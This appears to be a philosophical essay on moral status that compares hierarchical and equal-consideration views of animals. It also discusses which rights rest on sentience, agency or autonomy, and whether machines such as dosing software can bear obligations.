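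Status can remove this result if we divide the mouse's level by 0.1 instead of applying the multiplication formula again. Multiplying gives 0.9, which makes the mouse look even worse off. Dividing gives 90, against 10 for the human, so now the human needs help. A hierarchical theory therefore has to use status in two opposite ways, to shrink the value of a benefit to the mouse and to raise how well off the mouse counts as being.

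Kagan makes a similar argument about rights. If a fish had the same right not to be killed as a person, killing one fish to save one human would be wrong, just as killing one person to save another is. Kagan rejects the reply that only people have such rights, because he thinks these rights rest on capacities such as autonomy, which many animals have to some degree. He concludes that animals have weaker rights, meaning a smaller benefit is enough to justify overriding them.

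*Animal Rights*, a chapter in a handbook on the philosophy of rights, compares three views about how strong animals' rights are. For illustration, it supposes that we may kill one member of a species to save a million others, and that a human's interest in survival is a million times as strong as an ant's.

| View | We may kill one human to save | We may kill one ant |
|---|---|---|
| Rights have equal weight | A million ants | To save a million humans |
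| Rights are proportional to interests | A trillion ants | To save one human |
| Interests also count for less (Kagan) | Perhaps a quintillion ants | Perhaps for fun |

The step from a trillion to a quintillion is a further millionfold discount for the ant's lower status. With that discount, killing an ant requires a benefit worth only a millionth of a human life, or about 42 minutes of an eighty-year life, so an enjoyable enough afternoon might justify it. The chapter leaves open whether the differences between humans and other animals are significant enough to justify gaps this large.

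Kagan accepts several uncomfortable consequences. Beings with much greater capacities than ours would have a higher status than we do. Humans with severe cognitive impairments would have a lower one, although he raises it somewhat because they could have been persons. Ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, so it seems they should differ slightly in status. To avoid this, he suggests that status may stay the same over a range of capacities and then step up to another level. Because people could not investigate the mind of every animal they meet, he thinks a workable morality might have only about six levels. He does not think that hierarchy excuses how people treat animals now, which he calls a moral horror.

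Sebo is a unitarian and accepts almost none of the intuitions Kagan relies on. He argues that people tend to underestimate animals' capacities and to blame an animal's limited life on its nature rather than its living conditions. They also favour their own species, and would have to change a great deal if animals mattered more. Rounding our estimates up would not fix this, because our sense of how far to round will have the same bias. Sebo adds that people may mistake other reasons for helping humans, such as knowing better how to help them, for a difference in status. He would rather rely more on general principles, such as equal consideration, and less on imagined conflicts between a human and a fish.

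This criticism weakens the arguments about mice and fish more than Kagan's basic argument, which does not depend on anyone's reaction to a particular case. DeGrazia and Millum's point about relevance is a better objection to the basic argument. Greater autonomy may well give someone a stronger claim to make her own choices, but it does not follow that her headache matters more. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) also disputes Kagan's claim that unitarianism demands too much of people.

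Delon's main objection is that Kagan counts capacity for welfare twice. If a human can have ten times as much welfare as a mouse, she may already have ten times as much to lose by dying. If this greater capacity also gives her ten times the status, her death matters a hundred times as much as the mouse's. Schukraft replied that a hierarchical theory can avoid this if status depends on different features from those that determine capacity for welfare. Delon agreed, but did not see why features unrelated to what can harm or benefit a being should affect how we treat it.

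The profile view can avoid the problem for features such as autonomy. Autonomy is relevant to whether we may overrule someone's decisions, and it can strengthen her claim against being overruled without changing how much her pain matters. The problem arises when we combine autonomy and everything else into one number and apply it to every interest the being has.

It is also unclear how to calculate the number. Schukraft quotes Jean Kazez, who supports hierarchy herself, on bower birds, crows and wolves. The bower bird ranks highest for artistic ability, the crow for intelligence and the wolf for sociability. Kazez thinks that we cannot put the three animals in order, and that they are not simply tied either. Before we could use Kagan's multiplier to assign any of these animals a status, we would need a way to weigh their abilities against each other.

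### Range properties and cut-offs

Rawls proposed a way for people to have equal status although their abilities differ. He based equal status on having a sense of justice and a conception of the good to at least a minimum degree. He called this a range property, which all beings whose underlying capacities fall within a certain range have equally. Passing an exam is similar. A student who gets 95 per cent and a student who gets 55 per cent have both passed, and neither has passed more than the other.

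*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that any cut-off for a higher moral status is arbitrary. If a capacity of 5 is enough, it is unclear why 4.9 is not. Natural laws determine the temperature at which water freezes, but no natural law sets a threshold for moral status. An exam board can set a pass mark by convention, but letting social convention set the threshold for moral status would allow a prejudiced society to draw the line wherever it liked.

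A common reply is that the threshold is merely vague. A minimum voting age of three is clearly too low and one of thirty too high, even if nobody can show that eighteen is exactly right. But the vague zone has edges too, and a being just outside it differs very little from one just inside. Vagueness also matters more when a lot depends on the answer. A parent can tell a child to come in when it gets dark without saying exactly when that is, but such a rule is harder to accept for deciding which beings people may kill.

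Kagan's alternative gives some status to any being with any autonomy, and stronger rights to beings with more. Applied consistently, this ranks people with more autonomy above people with less. One could instead give every autonomous being the same status. But the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a creature that makes only three choices in its life, one per decade, each about lunch, and it is hard to believe that this creature has the same status as an adult human.

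*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that we need thresholds, but that crossing one should raise a being's status only slightly. In its example, a dolphin scores 4 for capacity and a three-year-old child scores 6, with the threshold at 5. If crossing the threshold brought a large jump, the dolphin might have a status of 4 and the child a status of 10, although their capacities are close and the threshold could as easily have been set elsewhere. The child should therefore rank only slightly above the dolphin. But if the child and an adult are equals, the adult also ranks only slightly above the dolphin. We therefore cannot believe both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above all other animals.

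This argument assumes that the adult, the child and the dolphin can all be ranked on a single scale. The profile view allows a separate scale for each component. The child and the adult could have equally strong claims not to be tortured, while only the adult has a claim to manage her own money. The view therefore doesn't need a single threshold above which a being gets every component, but it doesn't justify ranking humans far above dolphins in every respect. If a dolphin can suffer as much as a three-year-old, a defender of the profile view has to explain why its claim not to suffer should be any weaker than the child's.

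Separate scales may also need separate cut-offs, and each can be arbitrary. A country with different minimum ages for driving, voting and buying alcohol has drawn three debatable lines instead of one. But someone who is a day too young to vote can still hold a driving licence.

### Whether one number is good enough

Schukraft wrote his report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to help people decide how to divide limited resources among many kinds of animal. He uses "status-adjusted welfare", which multiplies an animal's welfare by a status between 0 and 1. Unitarians can use this measure too, by giving every being with standing the same status.

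In the discussion that followed, Schukraft said he was sympathetic to the idea that moral status is "somehow multidimensional", or depends on the context or on who is acting, but he was unsure how much practical value is lost by ignoring this. Delon was also sympathetic. On the practical question, he said only that he liked Kagan's move to a few workable levels, which he compared with R. M. Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thinking. Neither gave a case in which using one number would lead to the wrong decision.

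For Schukraft's purpose, the loss may well be small. Someone choosing between better housing for hens and better slaughter methods for fish mainly needs to know how many animals each option would help and how much suffering it would prevent. Most of what matters to that choice is a single component, protection from suffering. The size of the status multiplier could still change the decision, but adding more dimensions would not help get that number right.

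If welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, a robot that can make decisions but cannot suffer has zero welfare. Its status-adjusted welfare is then also zero, whatever status we give it, so overruling all its decisions would count as no loss to it. That may be the right answer, but we would have reached it without asking whether the robot has a claim to decide for itself. The robot might score above zero on theories of welfare that count satisfying a desire or achieving something as good in itself, but its owner still could not tell from the score which decisions to leave to the robot.

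### Doing without the word

Delon holds that a being's moral status consists in the treatment that moral agents owe it, and he attributes a similar view to James Rachels. If that is right, a complete list of what we owe a dog is also a complete account of its moral status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* mentions Benjamin Sachs and Oscar Horta in connection with a bolder option, abandoning the concept of moral status.

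DeGrazia and Millum, citing Sachs, admit that we could always speak of obligations and interests instead of moral status. This has an advantage, because talk of moral status can easily lead to circular explanations. If someone asks why we should not kick a dog, "it would hurt the dog" is a better answer than "the dog has moral status", which only means that we have obligations such as not kicking it.

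DeGrazia and Millum defend the term "moral status" as a convenient way to express the general idea that a being matters in itself, apart from its usefulness to others. They would not replace it with "rights", because they think some simple animals have moral status but no rights. This is a good reason to keep the term, but it doesn't support the idea that status is an amount, because a being can matter in itself without any total that measures how much. They also say that moral status is not a real property of individuals, only a way of talking about obligations and their basis. The profile view is compatible with all of this, because a profile is a more detailed way of talking about the same obligations.

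The profile view has more trouble with the explanatory role that Clarke and Savulescu give the term "moral status". If one property explained everything we owe to every being, all beings could reasonably be said to have a single status, and the differences between their profiles would merely follow from it. DeGrazia and Millum's theory comes close to this, since it bases all such obligations on interests. If the obligations have different grounds, "moral status" names several explanations, which are clearer when given separately.

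If Sachs is right and we drop the term "moral status", we would have to describe the profile view differently, but its list of rights and obligations would stay the same. The problem of cut-offs would also remain, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out. We would still have to decide how much a mosquito must be able to feel before we owe it anything.

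## Obligations an entity bears

Equal consideration and hierarchy are both views about how others should treat a being, and neither covers the being's own obligations. Whether an adult's obligations are part of her moral standing depends on how broadly we define the term.

### Narrow and wide readings

Philosophers usually read moral standing narrowly, as only what others owe a being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines moral status this way. The wide reading covers all of a being's moral relations, so it also includes what the being owes others.

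The narrow reading leaves the obligations an entity bears out of its profile, so an adult's profile differs from a dog's only in the rights it contains. Being a moral agent can still matter, but only as a ground for rights. For example, the abilities that allow someone to keep a promise may also give her a right to run her own life. The wide reading counts obligations as components of the profile, so an entity that owes something to others has a profile even if nobody owes it anything.

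Including obligations in moral standing makes it harder to treat standing as an amount, because obligations are burdens. If a society imposed duties on a group of people and denied them every right, another duty would not raise their standing, but it would raise a total that counts obligations as points. Still, being answerable to others is not simply a burden, since adults would have reason to feel insulted if everyone treated them as incapable of doing wrong. The safest course is to list obligations separately from rights and not add the two together.

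### No rights without the capacity for duties

The choice of reading would matter much less if only beings that can have obligations could have rights. Kantians believe this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998), they hold that persons are the only moral agents and the only beings to whom we owe consideration for their own sakes.

Kant thought that autonomy, the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning, both gives rational beings their dignity and makes them subject to the moral law. On his view, rights are not a reward for doing one's duty. A social contract theory can link rights to duties more directly. *Animal Rights* describes one version in which only participants in the contract have rights, and only beings with advanced language and reason can participate.

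The American philosopher Carl Cohen used a similar idea in 1986 to defend experiments on animals. He agreed that animals should not suffer needlessly, but argued that only beings capable of autonomous moral judgement can have rights. Since animals cannot govern themselves by moral rules, he concluded that they have no rights for an experimenter to violate.

According to *Animal Rights*, Cohen accepts that animals matter for their own sakes. If that is correct, part of the dispute is about the word "right", as it was with DeGrazia and Millum. To deny that a rat has even a claim in Hohfeld's sense, Cohen would have to say that we have an obligation, for the rat's sake, not to cause it needless pain, but that we do not owe this obligation to the rat.

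### Infants and severely disabled adults

Infants and some adults with the most severe cognitive disabilities cannot make moral judgements. If having rights required this capacity, an experiment on an infant would not violate the infant's rights. Almost everyone rejects this conclusion, so they have to reject the requirement too.

Some philosophers who support animal rights dislike this argument. Eva Kittay and Alice Crary object that the comparisons with animals that often accompany it reduce disabled people to a list of missing abilities. Lori Gruen worries that an audience might respond by treating disabled people worse instead of animals better. These are good reasons to present the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is unsound.

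One reply is that we should treat infants as if they had rights because doing otherwise would harm other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the distress of parents and the danger that an unloved infant will grow up to mistreat others. But these are reasons to protect the infant for the sake of the parents and future victims, so they don't give the infant standing of its own. Some contract theorists answer that people could reasonably refuse any agreement that failed to protect their children. Critics doubt that this protects children for their own sake.

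Another reply is that most infants will become moral agents, and we already treat potential as important when we give extra lessons to a musically gifted child. However, a potential American president has no right to command the army, so it is unclear why a potential moral agent should already have an agent's rights. The reply also does not cover an infant who will die of a disease within months, or an adult whose disability is permanent.

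Cohen's own reply is that humans belong to a kind whose members characteristically make moral judgements, and that this gives rights even to individuals who cannot make them. This is not simply a preference for our own species, because if there were intelligent Martians, the same reasoning would give a severely disabled Martian the same rights as a severely disabled human.

The main objection is that membership in a species depends on biological facts, such as ancestry and DNA. A species may matter morally because its typical members can reason, but it is hard to see why an individual who cannot reason should gain anything from belonging to it. Jeff McMahan imagines that scientists have greatly enhanced the intelligence of a group of chimpanzees. If these "Superchimps" came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change, and the ordinary chimpanzees would gain a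 higher status although nothing about them had changed.

Defining the kind in some other way does not help much. If the kind includes only beings capable of moral judgement, it excludes the people Cohen wanted to include. If having the right genes is enough to belong, the objection about biology applies again.

Cohen's reply also doesn't explain why belonging to a kind gives an infant rights but not obligations. Members of the infant's kind typically have obligations, but nobody thinks that the infant therefore has any. The natural explanation is that a right can protect someone who does nothing, while an obligation requires its bearer to do or refrain from something. But if a right-holder need not do anything, it is less clear why having a right should depend on a capacity for moral judgement.

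### Weaker and one-sided forms of reciprocity

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes a weaker condition, that a being can have rights against moral agents only if the being and the agents can adjust their behaviour to each other. A pet dog and its family can do this. A rat may be unable to do it with most people, but able to with someone who is fond of rats. It could therefore have a right against the rat lover that it does not have against anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that moral status should give every moral agent a reason to protect a being, whatever their relationship with it.

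Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, keeps Kant's view that only rational beings can have obligations, but argues that we can have obligations to animals even though they owe us nothing. In the passages that *Animal Rights* quotes, she says that sentient animals experience the world as good or bad for them and act accordingly. In her view, this makes them ends in themselves and gives them a right to freedom.

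Her view fits the logic of claims, since a claim requires someone else to have a duty but does not require its holder to have one. Similarly, only members of a parliament can pass a law, but the law can protect people who are too young to vote. On this view an infant also has claims, because things can already be good or bad for it, and these claims do not depend on its potential or its kind.

### Whether agency adds to what others owe

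Being a moral agent could still strengthen a being's rights or give it additional ones. Mary Anne Warren's *Moral Status* (1997) includes a principle of agents' rights, which gives moral agents full and equal basic rights, including rights to life and liberty. Under this principle, moral agency is sufficient for those rights but not necessary. Warren also thought that membership in a community, defined partly by biology and partly by social ties, could raise a being's status.

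Sebo connects rights with a broader sense of agency that includes animals. In *Can Animals Share Agency?*, Sebo (2013) distinguishes two kinds of agent. A propositional agent acts on judgements about what it has reason to do, as when someone eats a sandwich because she thinks she should. A perceptual agent acts on experiences in which something seems like a thing to pursue or avoid. Sebo's dog Smoky eats whenever food looks to him like something to eat, never because he thinks he should. People often act this way too.

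Each kind of agency supports different components, as Sebo describes them:

| | Perceptual agency is enough for | Perceptual agency is not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Life, liberty and property | Making informed decisions and giving informed consent |
| Responsibility | Some forms of criticism, reward and punishment | Praiseworthiness and blameworthiness |

Sebo takes these conclusions from his other work and does not defend them there. According to Wilcox's *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* (2020), Sebo's *Agency and Moral Status* (2017) gives humans and animals the same kind of status to the extent that they exercise the same kind of agency.

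If Sebo is right, an animal can have rights to life and liberty without having any obligations. But having the right to make informed decisions and being open to blame both require the ability to judge what one has reason to do. This would explain why adults usually have both, without assuming that they get the right in exchange for accepting blame.

In Sebo's account, agency adds protections, but beings without it might still have moral status. Wilcox makes agency, which he defines as the capacity for intentional action, both necessary and sufficient for moral status. This would exclude sentient beings that are not agents, but he argues that there are none, because a being must have desires, or something like them, to feel pleasure. Desires combine with beliefs, or with simpler states that work like beliefs, to give the being reasons that motivate it to act. He also argues that every agent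 is sentient, which matters more for robots because it would rule out a robot that acts intentionally but feels nothing.

### What bearing an obligation requires

Smoky is an agent in both Wilcox's sense and Sebo's, but on the ordinary view he has no obligations. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that philosophers use "moral agent" for several things, including having obligations, being accountable and being open to praise and blame, and that an entity may have some of these features without the others. She examines four capacities she considers necessary for moral agency: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

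To have an obligation, an entity must be able to understand a norm. Toddlers can act, but Semler thinks they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. How much understanding is necessary is less clear. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of what someone can do if she understands why an act is wrong: follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words and apply the same reasoning to a similar case. A person who always looked up the answer in a moral rulebook might behave perfectly without being able to do any of these things.

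The entity must also be able to comply. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quicker path home and injure a bystander, or a slower one and injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the quicker path, and be able to change his route for that reason. Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, a person may know that causing pain is wrong but have difficulty recognising pain in another person's face.

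Finally, the entity must be able to answer for a failure, which involves recognising that it did wrong, giving its reasons and trying to put things right. This condition may overlap with understanding the norm. If someone could never see that she had broken a promise, we would doubt that she knew what a promise was.

All of these abilities come in degrees, and Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, argues against treating moral agency as a threshold. What we expect of children also suggests that it isn't one. We expect a six-year-old not to hit her brother, but we don't expect her to keep a secret that could ruin a family.

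### Bound, blameworthy and liable to sanction

Suppose a woman promises to collect a friend from the airport, and another driver crashes into her car on the way. She had an obligation to collect her friend and did not meet it, but she is not to blame. She still owes her friend a call and an explanation, which someone who had promised nothing would not owe.

Someone can also owe compensation without having done wrong. Parents may have to pay for a window their two-year-old breaks, even if they were watching him carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, especially the legal duty to compensate for harm. Some of the writers it discusses, such as Helen Nissenbaum, focus on answerability instead.

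Sebo thinks it can be appropriate to criticise animals that are not blameworthy. In one of his cases, ten dogs tear up pillows while he is out, although they have learned not to. He thinks it is appropriate to criticise them, and even to criticise each dog for more than its own share of the damage. In another case, a military unit kills a family. The commanders knew what they were doing, the soldiers did not, and the unit's dogs acted from loyalty and aggression. Sebo allows for blaming the commanders and perhaps the soldiers, but he considers only whether to commend or criticise the dogs.

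A profile should record whether an entity has an obligation separately from whether it deserves blame for failing to meet it. Being subject to sanctions is weak evidence of either, because a legislature could make a robot liable for damage, and people might blame it, whether or not it had any moral obligations.

### Machines that conform to rules

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose a concept of moral agency that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. They begin with a "level of abstraction", the set of observable features that someone uses to describe a system. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

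- interactivity, meaning that it changes its state in response to a stimulus
- autonomy, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus
- adaptability, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes

Morality then works as a threshold on the observable features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

Software that controls a hospital painkiller pump might adjust the flow when a nurse enters a patient's weight, reduce it at night without any new input, and revise its dosing rule as it collects data on patients. At this level of description, the software is an agent. If the threshold is 10 milligrams an hour, it is good as long as it never exceeds that dose, and evil if it does so even once. An engineer who reads the whole program may see one fixed rule that takes past data as input. At her level of description,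 the software does not adapt, so it is not an agent.

One objection is that an entity can conform to a rule without having an obligation to follow it, as a kettle does when it switches itself off once the water boils. The three criteria do not require the pump's software to represent the limit of 10 milligrams, let alone understand why exceeding it would be wrong. The manufacturer or the hospital has the obligation to keep the dose below the limit, and owes it to the patient.

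Floridi and Sanders can accept much of this, because they separate the morality of agents from their responsibility. Their concept of moral agency may be useful for identifying and correcting harmful software without first settling whether it has a mind, but it adds no obligations to the software's profile. They accept that their approach greatly widens the class of moral agents, which also includes animals and organisations. A dog that bit a child could count as evil on this approach, although on the ordinary view it has wronged nobody.

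*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It examines whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Even then, the program would not automatically become responsible, and there might be nobody to blame.

Semler considers Floridi and Sanders's account revisionary and argues from the stricter requirements. She thinks a machine without consciousness could in principle meet all of them. Beliefs and intentions need not feel like anything, and on the most popular theory a desire is a state with a certain role in producing action, not a feeling. A machine could also learn that people want to avoid pain, count this as a reason and change its plans accordingly, without ever having felt pain. Her view conflicts with Wilcox's claim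 that all agents are sentient.

Carissa Véliz disagrees. She calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that a moral agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to be moved by what its actions do to others. Semler answers that people can understand why it is wrong to harm an octopus without knowing what an octopus feels. But those people have felt pain themselves, so the example does not show that a being with no feelings could understand the wrong. Semler admits this limitation and calls her argument partly speculative. Her argument may also not persuade those who think moral responsibility depends on emotions such as guilt and resentment.

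Semler's argument is more convincing about having obligations than about deserving blame. If a machine can recognise that a patient will be hurt, treat this as a reason to stop and then stop, it is hard to see how guilt would make it better able to do what it ought to do. But guilt may well matter to whether it makes sense to be angry at the machine afterwards. Semler says that praise meant to make an agent feel happy would be out of place for a machine without consciousness, and the same seems true of punishment meant to make it suffer.

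Whether a machine can have obligations also affects what claims people have. If the pump's software only conforms to a limit, the patient has a claim against the hospital and the manufacturer. If a more capable machine owed it to her to keep the dose safe, she would, by correlativity, also have a claim against the machine. Semler notes that such a machine might not be a moral patient, if being one requires consciousness. It would then have obligations to others but no claims against them, the reverse of an infant's profile. On the narrow reading, it would have no moral standing.

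## Rights an entity holds, and what each one rests on

If every right rested on the same property, we could sum up an entity's rights by saying how much of that property it has. The profile view is therefore justified only if at least some rights rest on different properties. Whether they do depends partly on what rights are for, which philosophers have debated for centuries.

### What a right does for its holder

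According to the interest theory, a right furthers the interests of whoever holds it. In Joseph Raz's version, a being has a right when some aspect of its well-being is reason enough to put someone else under a duty. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. H. L. A. Hart, a will theorist, called the right-holder a "small scale sovereign".

Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's ladder and promises to return it by Friday. On the interest theory, the neighbour has a right to the ladder on Friday because it is good for her to have it back, or to be able to rely on promises. On the will theory, she has the right because she can choose to let him keep it longer. On this second theory, every right therefore includes what Hohfeld called a power over a claim.

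The theories disagree about infants and animals. The will theory gives rights only to those who can release others from a duty, so an infant, a dog and an adult in a coma have none. Yet most people think that all three have a right not to be tortured. Some will theorists answer that parents exercise this control on the infant's behalf, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they struggle to explain this without circularity. Parents also cannot give anyone permission to torture their child, so it is unclear what control they would be exercising.

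The will theory also has trouble with some rights of adults. An adult cannot waive her right not to be enslaved, and this seems to make it one of her most important rights rather than no right at all.

The interest theory handles these cases easily but has difficulty with others. If a man's wife wins the lottery, he has a strong interest in the payout, but only she has a right to it. Conversely, a judge may have the power to send someone to prison for life, though no interest of the judge's could justify it. Raz himself bases a journalist's right to protect her sources on the public's interest in independent media. Frances Kamm objects that Raz's definition requires the journalist's own interest to be sufficient to create the duty, and that on this account it is not.

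Both theories are about what rights do, which may differ from what they rest on. A smoke alarm protects tenants, but the landlord may have installed it because his insurer required it. In Matthew Kramer's version of the interest theory, a right must do something typically good for that type of holder, but something other than that benefit may justify the right. If he is correct, all rights could serve interests and still have different grounds.

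Gopal Sreenivasan combines the two theories. On his view, a claim-right gives its holder as much control over another's duty as is good for her. That could be no control for an infant and a great deal for the owner of the ladder.

### Quinn's two moralities

In 1984, the American philosopher Warren Quinn separated two possible grounds, the morality of humanity and the morality of respect. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) describes them as partly overlapping systems of obligation rather than rival theories. The morality of humanity, in the sense of being humane, is about promoting welfare, including the welfare of animals. The morality of respect limits how we may treat rational agents, because they have the authority to direct their own lives even when they do it badly.

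Suppose a man with a bad knee wants to run a marathon. The morality of humanity gives his wife a reason to hide his running shoes, but the morality of respect gives her a reason not to. If their dog has the bad knee and wants to chase a ball, she can hide the ball, because the morality of respect gives her no reason not to.

Mogensen gives the example of someone who worries about his vegan housemate's health and secretly adds meat to her lentil stew, in amounts too small for her to detect. He wrongs her even if the meat does her good, whether she avoids meat for her own benefit or on moral grounds. He still wrongs her if his aim is to give her enough protein to look after her sick mother. Mogensen uses the case to show that respect for autonomy covers more than people's choices about what is good for themselves.

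Quinn and Jeff McMahan think many animals are protected only by the morality of humanity. The position of infants is less clear. Quinn bases rights of respect on what he calls the capacity to will, which infants lack. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claims only that this capacity is sufficient for such rights, so infants might qualify in some other way.

### Six rights compared

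The table gives a plausible ground for each of six rights and indicates whether an ordinary adult, a newborn and a dog have it. Several of the answers are controversial.

| Right | Likely ground | Adult | Infant | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to be made to suffer | Sentience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not to be killed | An interest in staying alive, and in adults also autonomy | Yes | Yes, on most views | Probably, but a weaker one |
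| Not to be owned | Sentience, agency or autonomy | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| To direct one's own life | Autonomy | Yes | Not yet | At most over small matters |
| To be treated fairly | Being able to benefit as much as others from what there is to share | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| To have a political voice | Being able to judge public questions, and living under the government in question | Yes | Not yet | No vote, but perhaps a representative |

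### Suffering and killing

The right not to be made to suffer is the least controversial of the six. According to *Animal Rights*, many twentieth-century animal ethicists thought it was the only right animals had. An adult human's form of this right differs from a dog's because the human can waive it. A tattooist may hurt a customer who has agreed to it, but a vet who hurts a dog needs some other justification, such as the dog's health.

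Insects are a hard case because it is uncertain whether they are sentient. This uncertainty does not challenge the use of sentience as the ground for a right. Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed eight indicators of sentience in invertebrates, including pain receptors and whether an injured animal seems to value a local anaesthetic. Their work led the British government to include octopuses and crabs in its animal sentience law of 2022. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues then found strong evidence that adult flies and cockroaches can feel pain, though they did not recommend classifying them as sentient for any particular purpose.

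The philosopher Michael Tooley thinks a being can have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life. In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), he points out that most adults would rather suffer an hour of torture than die, so killing an adult seems worse than torturing him for an hour. But he thinks it is seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour and not seriously wrong to kill it.

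He explains the difference with an analysis of rights. To say that someone has a right to something is roughly to say three things:

- She is a subject of experiences.
- She is capable of wanting the thing.
- If she does want it, other people have an obligation not to deprive her of it.

A being can only want what it has the concepts to think about. To want to continue existing as a subject of experiences, it must have the concept of such a subject and believe that it is one. Tooley concludes that only a being with this kind of self-consciousness has a right to life. He thinks infanticide can be permissible because newborn infants lack it. He also thinks adult cats, dogs and polar bears may well have a right to life.

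This argument is weakest where it links having a right to something with being able to want it. A baby cannot want treatment for meningitis, because it has no idea what meningitis is, but it seems to have a right to the treatment. Tooley considers a young child who has inherited an estate, and is inclined to say that the child has no right to it yet because she cannot sell it or give it away. That view is close to the will theory, and someone who accepts the interest theory has little reason to agree.

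On the interest theory, dying can be bad for a being that never thinks about its future, because it loses the good experiences it would have had. In *Animal rights and animal experiments*, the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane applies Raz's definition to animals and argues that their interests in staying alive and in not suffering are each strong enough to give them rights against experimenters.

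An interest in staying alive cannot fully explain why it is wrong to kill adults. A woman of 20 usually has far more to lose by dying than a woman of 90, yet murdering one seems as wrong as murdering the other. Mogensen adds that it is seriously wrong to kill someone painlessly against his wishes even if his life is so bad that living longer would not benefit him. Like McMahan, he thinks killing a person is wrong mainly because it fails to respect her autonomy. McMahan does not extend this to rescues, where he thinks it can matter how much each person stands to lose.

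The right not to be killed may therefore have two grounds, welfare and autonomy. This makes a newborn infant a hard case. It has no autonomy, so its right would have to rest on welfare alone, like a dog's, but most people think killing an infant is much worse than killing a dog. One explanation is that the infant usually has a longer and richer life ahead of it. Like the appeal to potential, this explanation does not cover an infant who will soon die.

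### Ownership and running one's own life

Owning something involves several rights over it, including the power to sell it or give it away. The right not to be owned is largely an immunity, because nobody has these powers over an entity that holds it. For example, parents decide where their baby lives and what it eats, but they cannot sell it.

Gary Francione argues that sentience alone determines whether a being has a right not to be treated as a resource. Many animal rights theorists agree that animals should not be property. According to Global Policy, they argue that people will keep harming animals until they abolish animal ownership, just as ending the harms to slaves required abolishing slavery.

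Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, rejects this analogy with slavery for most animals, because he thinks liberty is good for them only when it makes them feel better. He argues in *Animal rights without liberation* that most sentient animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake because they are not autonomous agents. On his view, a dog with a kind owner loses nothing by being owned. He makes an exception for great apes, whales and dolphins.

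Infants are not autonomous either, so the same reasoning would seem to allow people to own them. One could reply that an infant has an interest in not growing up as someone's property. But some people have cognitive disabilities so severe that they will never be autonomous, and hardly anyone thinks owning them would be acceptable.

*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* argues that Cochrane uses the wrong conception of liberty. He relies on a positive conception, roughly the ability to govern oneself. On a republican conception, a slave is unfree as long as his master could interfere with him at will, even if the master never does. On this view, a being needs only a capacity for agency to have an interest in liberty, and dogs plausibly have this capacity.

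A hard case is a well-treated slave whose owner has conditioned him to want to be a slave. Tooley thinks this violates the slave's right to freedom, because he would want to be free without the conditioning. This test is hard to apply to dogs. People have bred them over many generations to enjoy living with humans, so they have no earlier, unaltered wishes to compare with their current ones.

The right to direct one's own life has a clearer basis. Mogensen describes an autonomous agent as someone who can reflect on her options, judge reasonably well which are worth pursuing, and act on her judgement. He thinks these abilities, together with adequate information and no history of certain kinds of manipulation, are sufficient for autonomy, though perhaps not necessary. Infants have none of these abilities. Dogs make choices, and Martha Nussbaum argues that sentient animals have a right to some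 control over their environment. But taking a box of chocolates away from a dog does not undermine any authority over its own life.

The case of a man who gives away his savings during a manic episode is harder to judge. Mogensen notes that mania and addiction can interfere with the capacity for self-government. If the man's family freeze his bank account, they overrule what he wants now but may protect his ability to run his life once he recovers. In a similar example from Tooley, a patient with temporary depression says he wishes he were dead. A psychiatrist who killed him because he said this would violate his right to life.

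### Fairness and political voice

When several beings could benefit similarly from something, there is a reason to share it fairly, whether equally or in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this reason may not apply to beings without full moral status, in which case a farmer need not divide food fairly between his cows and chickens. But if the reason depends only on being able to benefit to a similar degree, it applies to two hungry cows as much as to two hungry people.

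Suppose a woman has two dogs and two biscuits, and gives both biscuits to one dog while the other is asleep. The first dog enjoys the second biscuit as much as the sleeping dog would have, so no welfare is lost, and neither dog is upset. Equal consideration does not determine how to divide the biscuits. If she had treated two friends this way, the one who got nothing could reasonably complain, even after finding out years later. It seems odd to make the same complaint on behalf of the dog.

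The dog's inability to notice unfairness does not explain this, because newborn infants cannot notice it either. If parents put all their savings in trust for one newborn twin, they treat the other unfairly, though this may be because the other twin will grow up and need the money. If one twin got an extra lullaby, the case would look more like the biscuit case. So it is unclear whether fairness applies to all beings with comparable interests or only to those who can, or will be able to, care how others treat them.

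A vote is only useful to someone who can form a view about public questions. Infants cannot do this yet, but the encyclopedia suggests that adults should act as trustees for children's future interests, and that failing to prepare children to vote would wrong them. According to *Animal Rights*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka would make domesticated animals citizens, treat wild animals as sovereign in their own communities, and give city animals that are neither wild nor domesticated a status in between. Dogs could have the right to live in a country and to be represented in some legislatures without having the vote. A representative can protect a dog's interests, but a voter also has a say in what counts as her own interests and in how the community treats everyone else.

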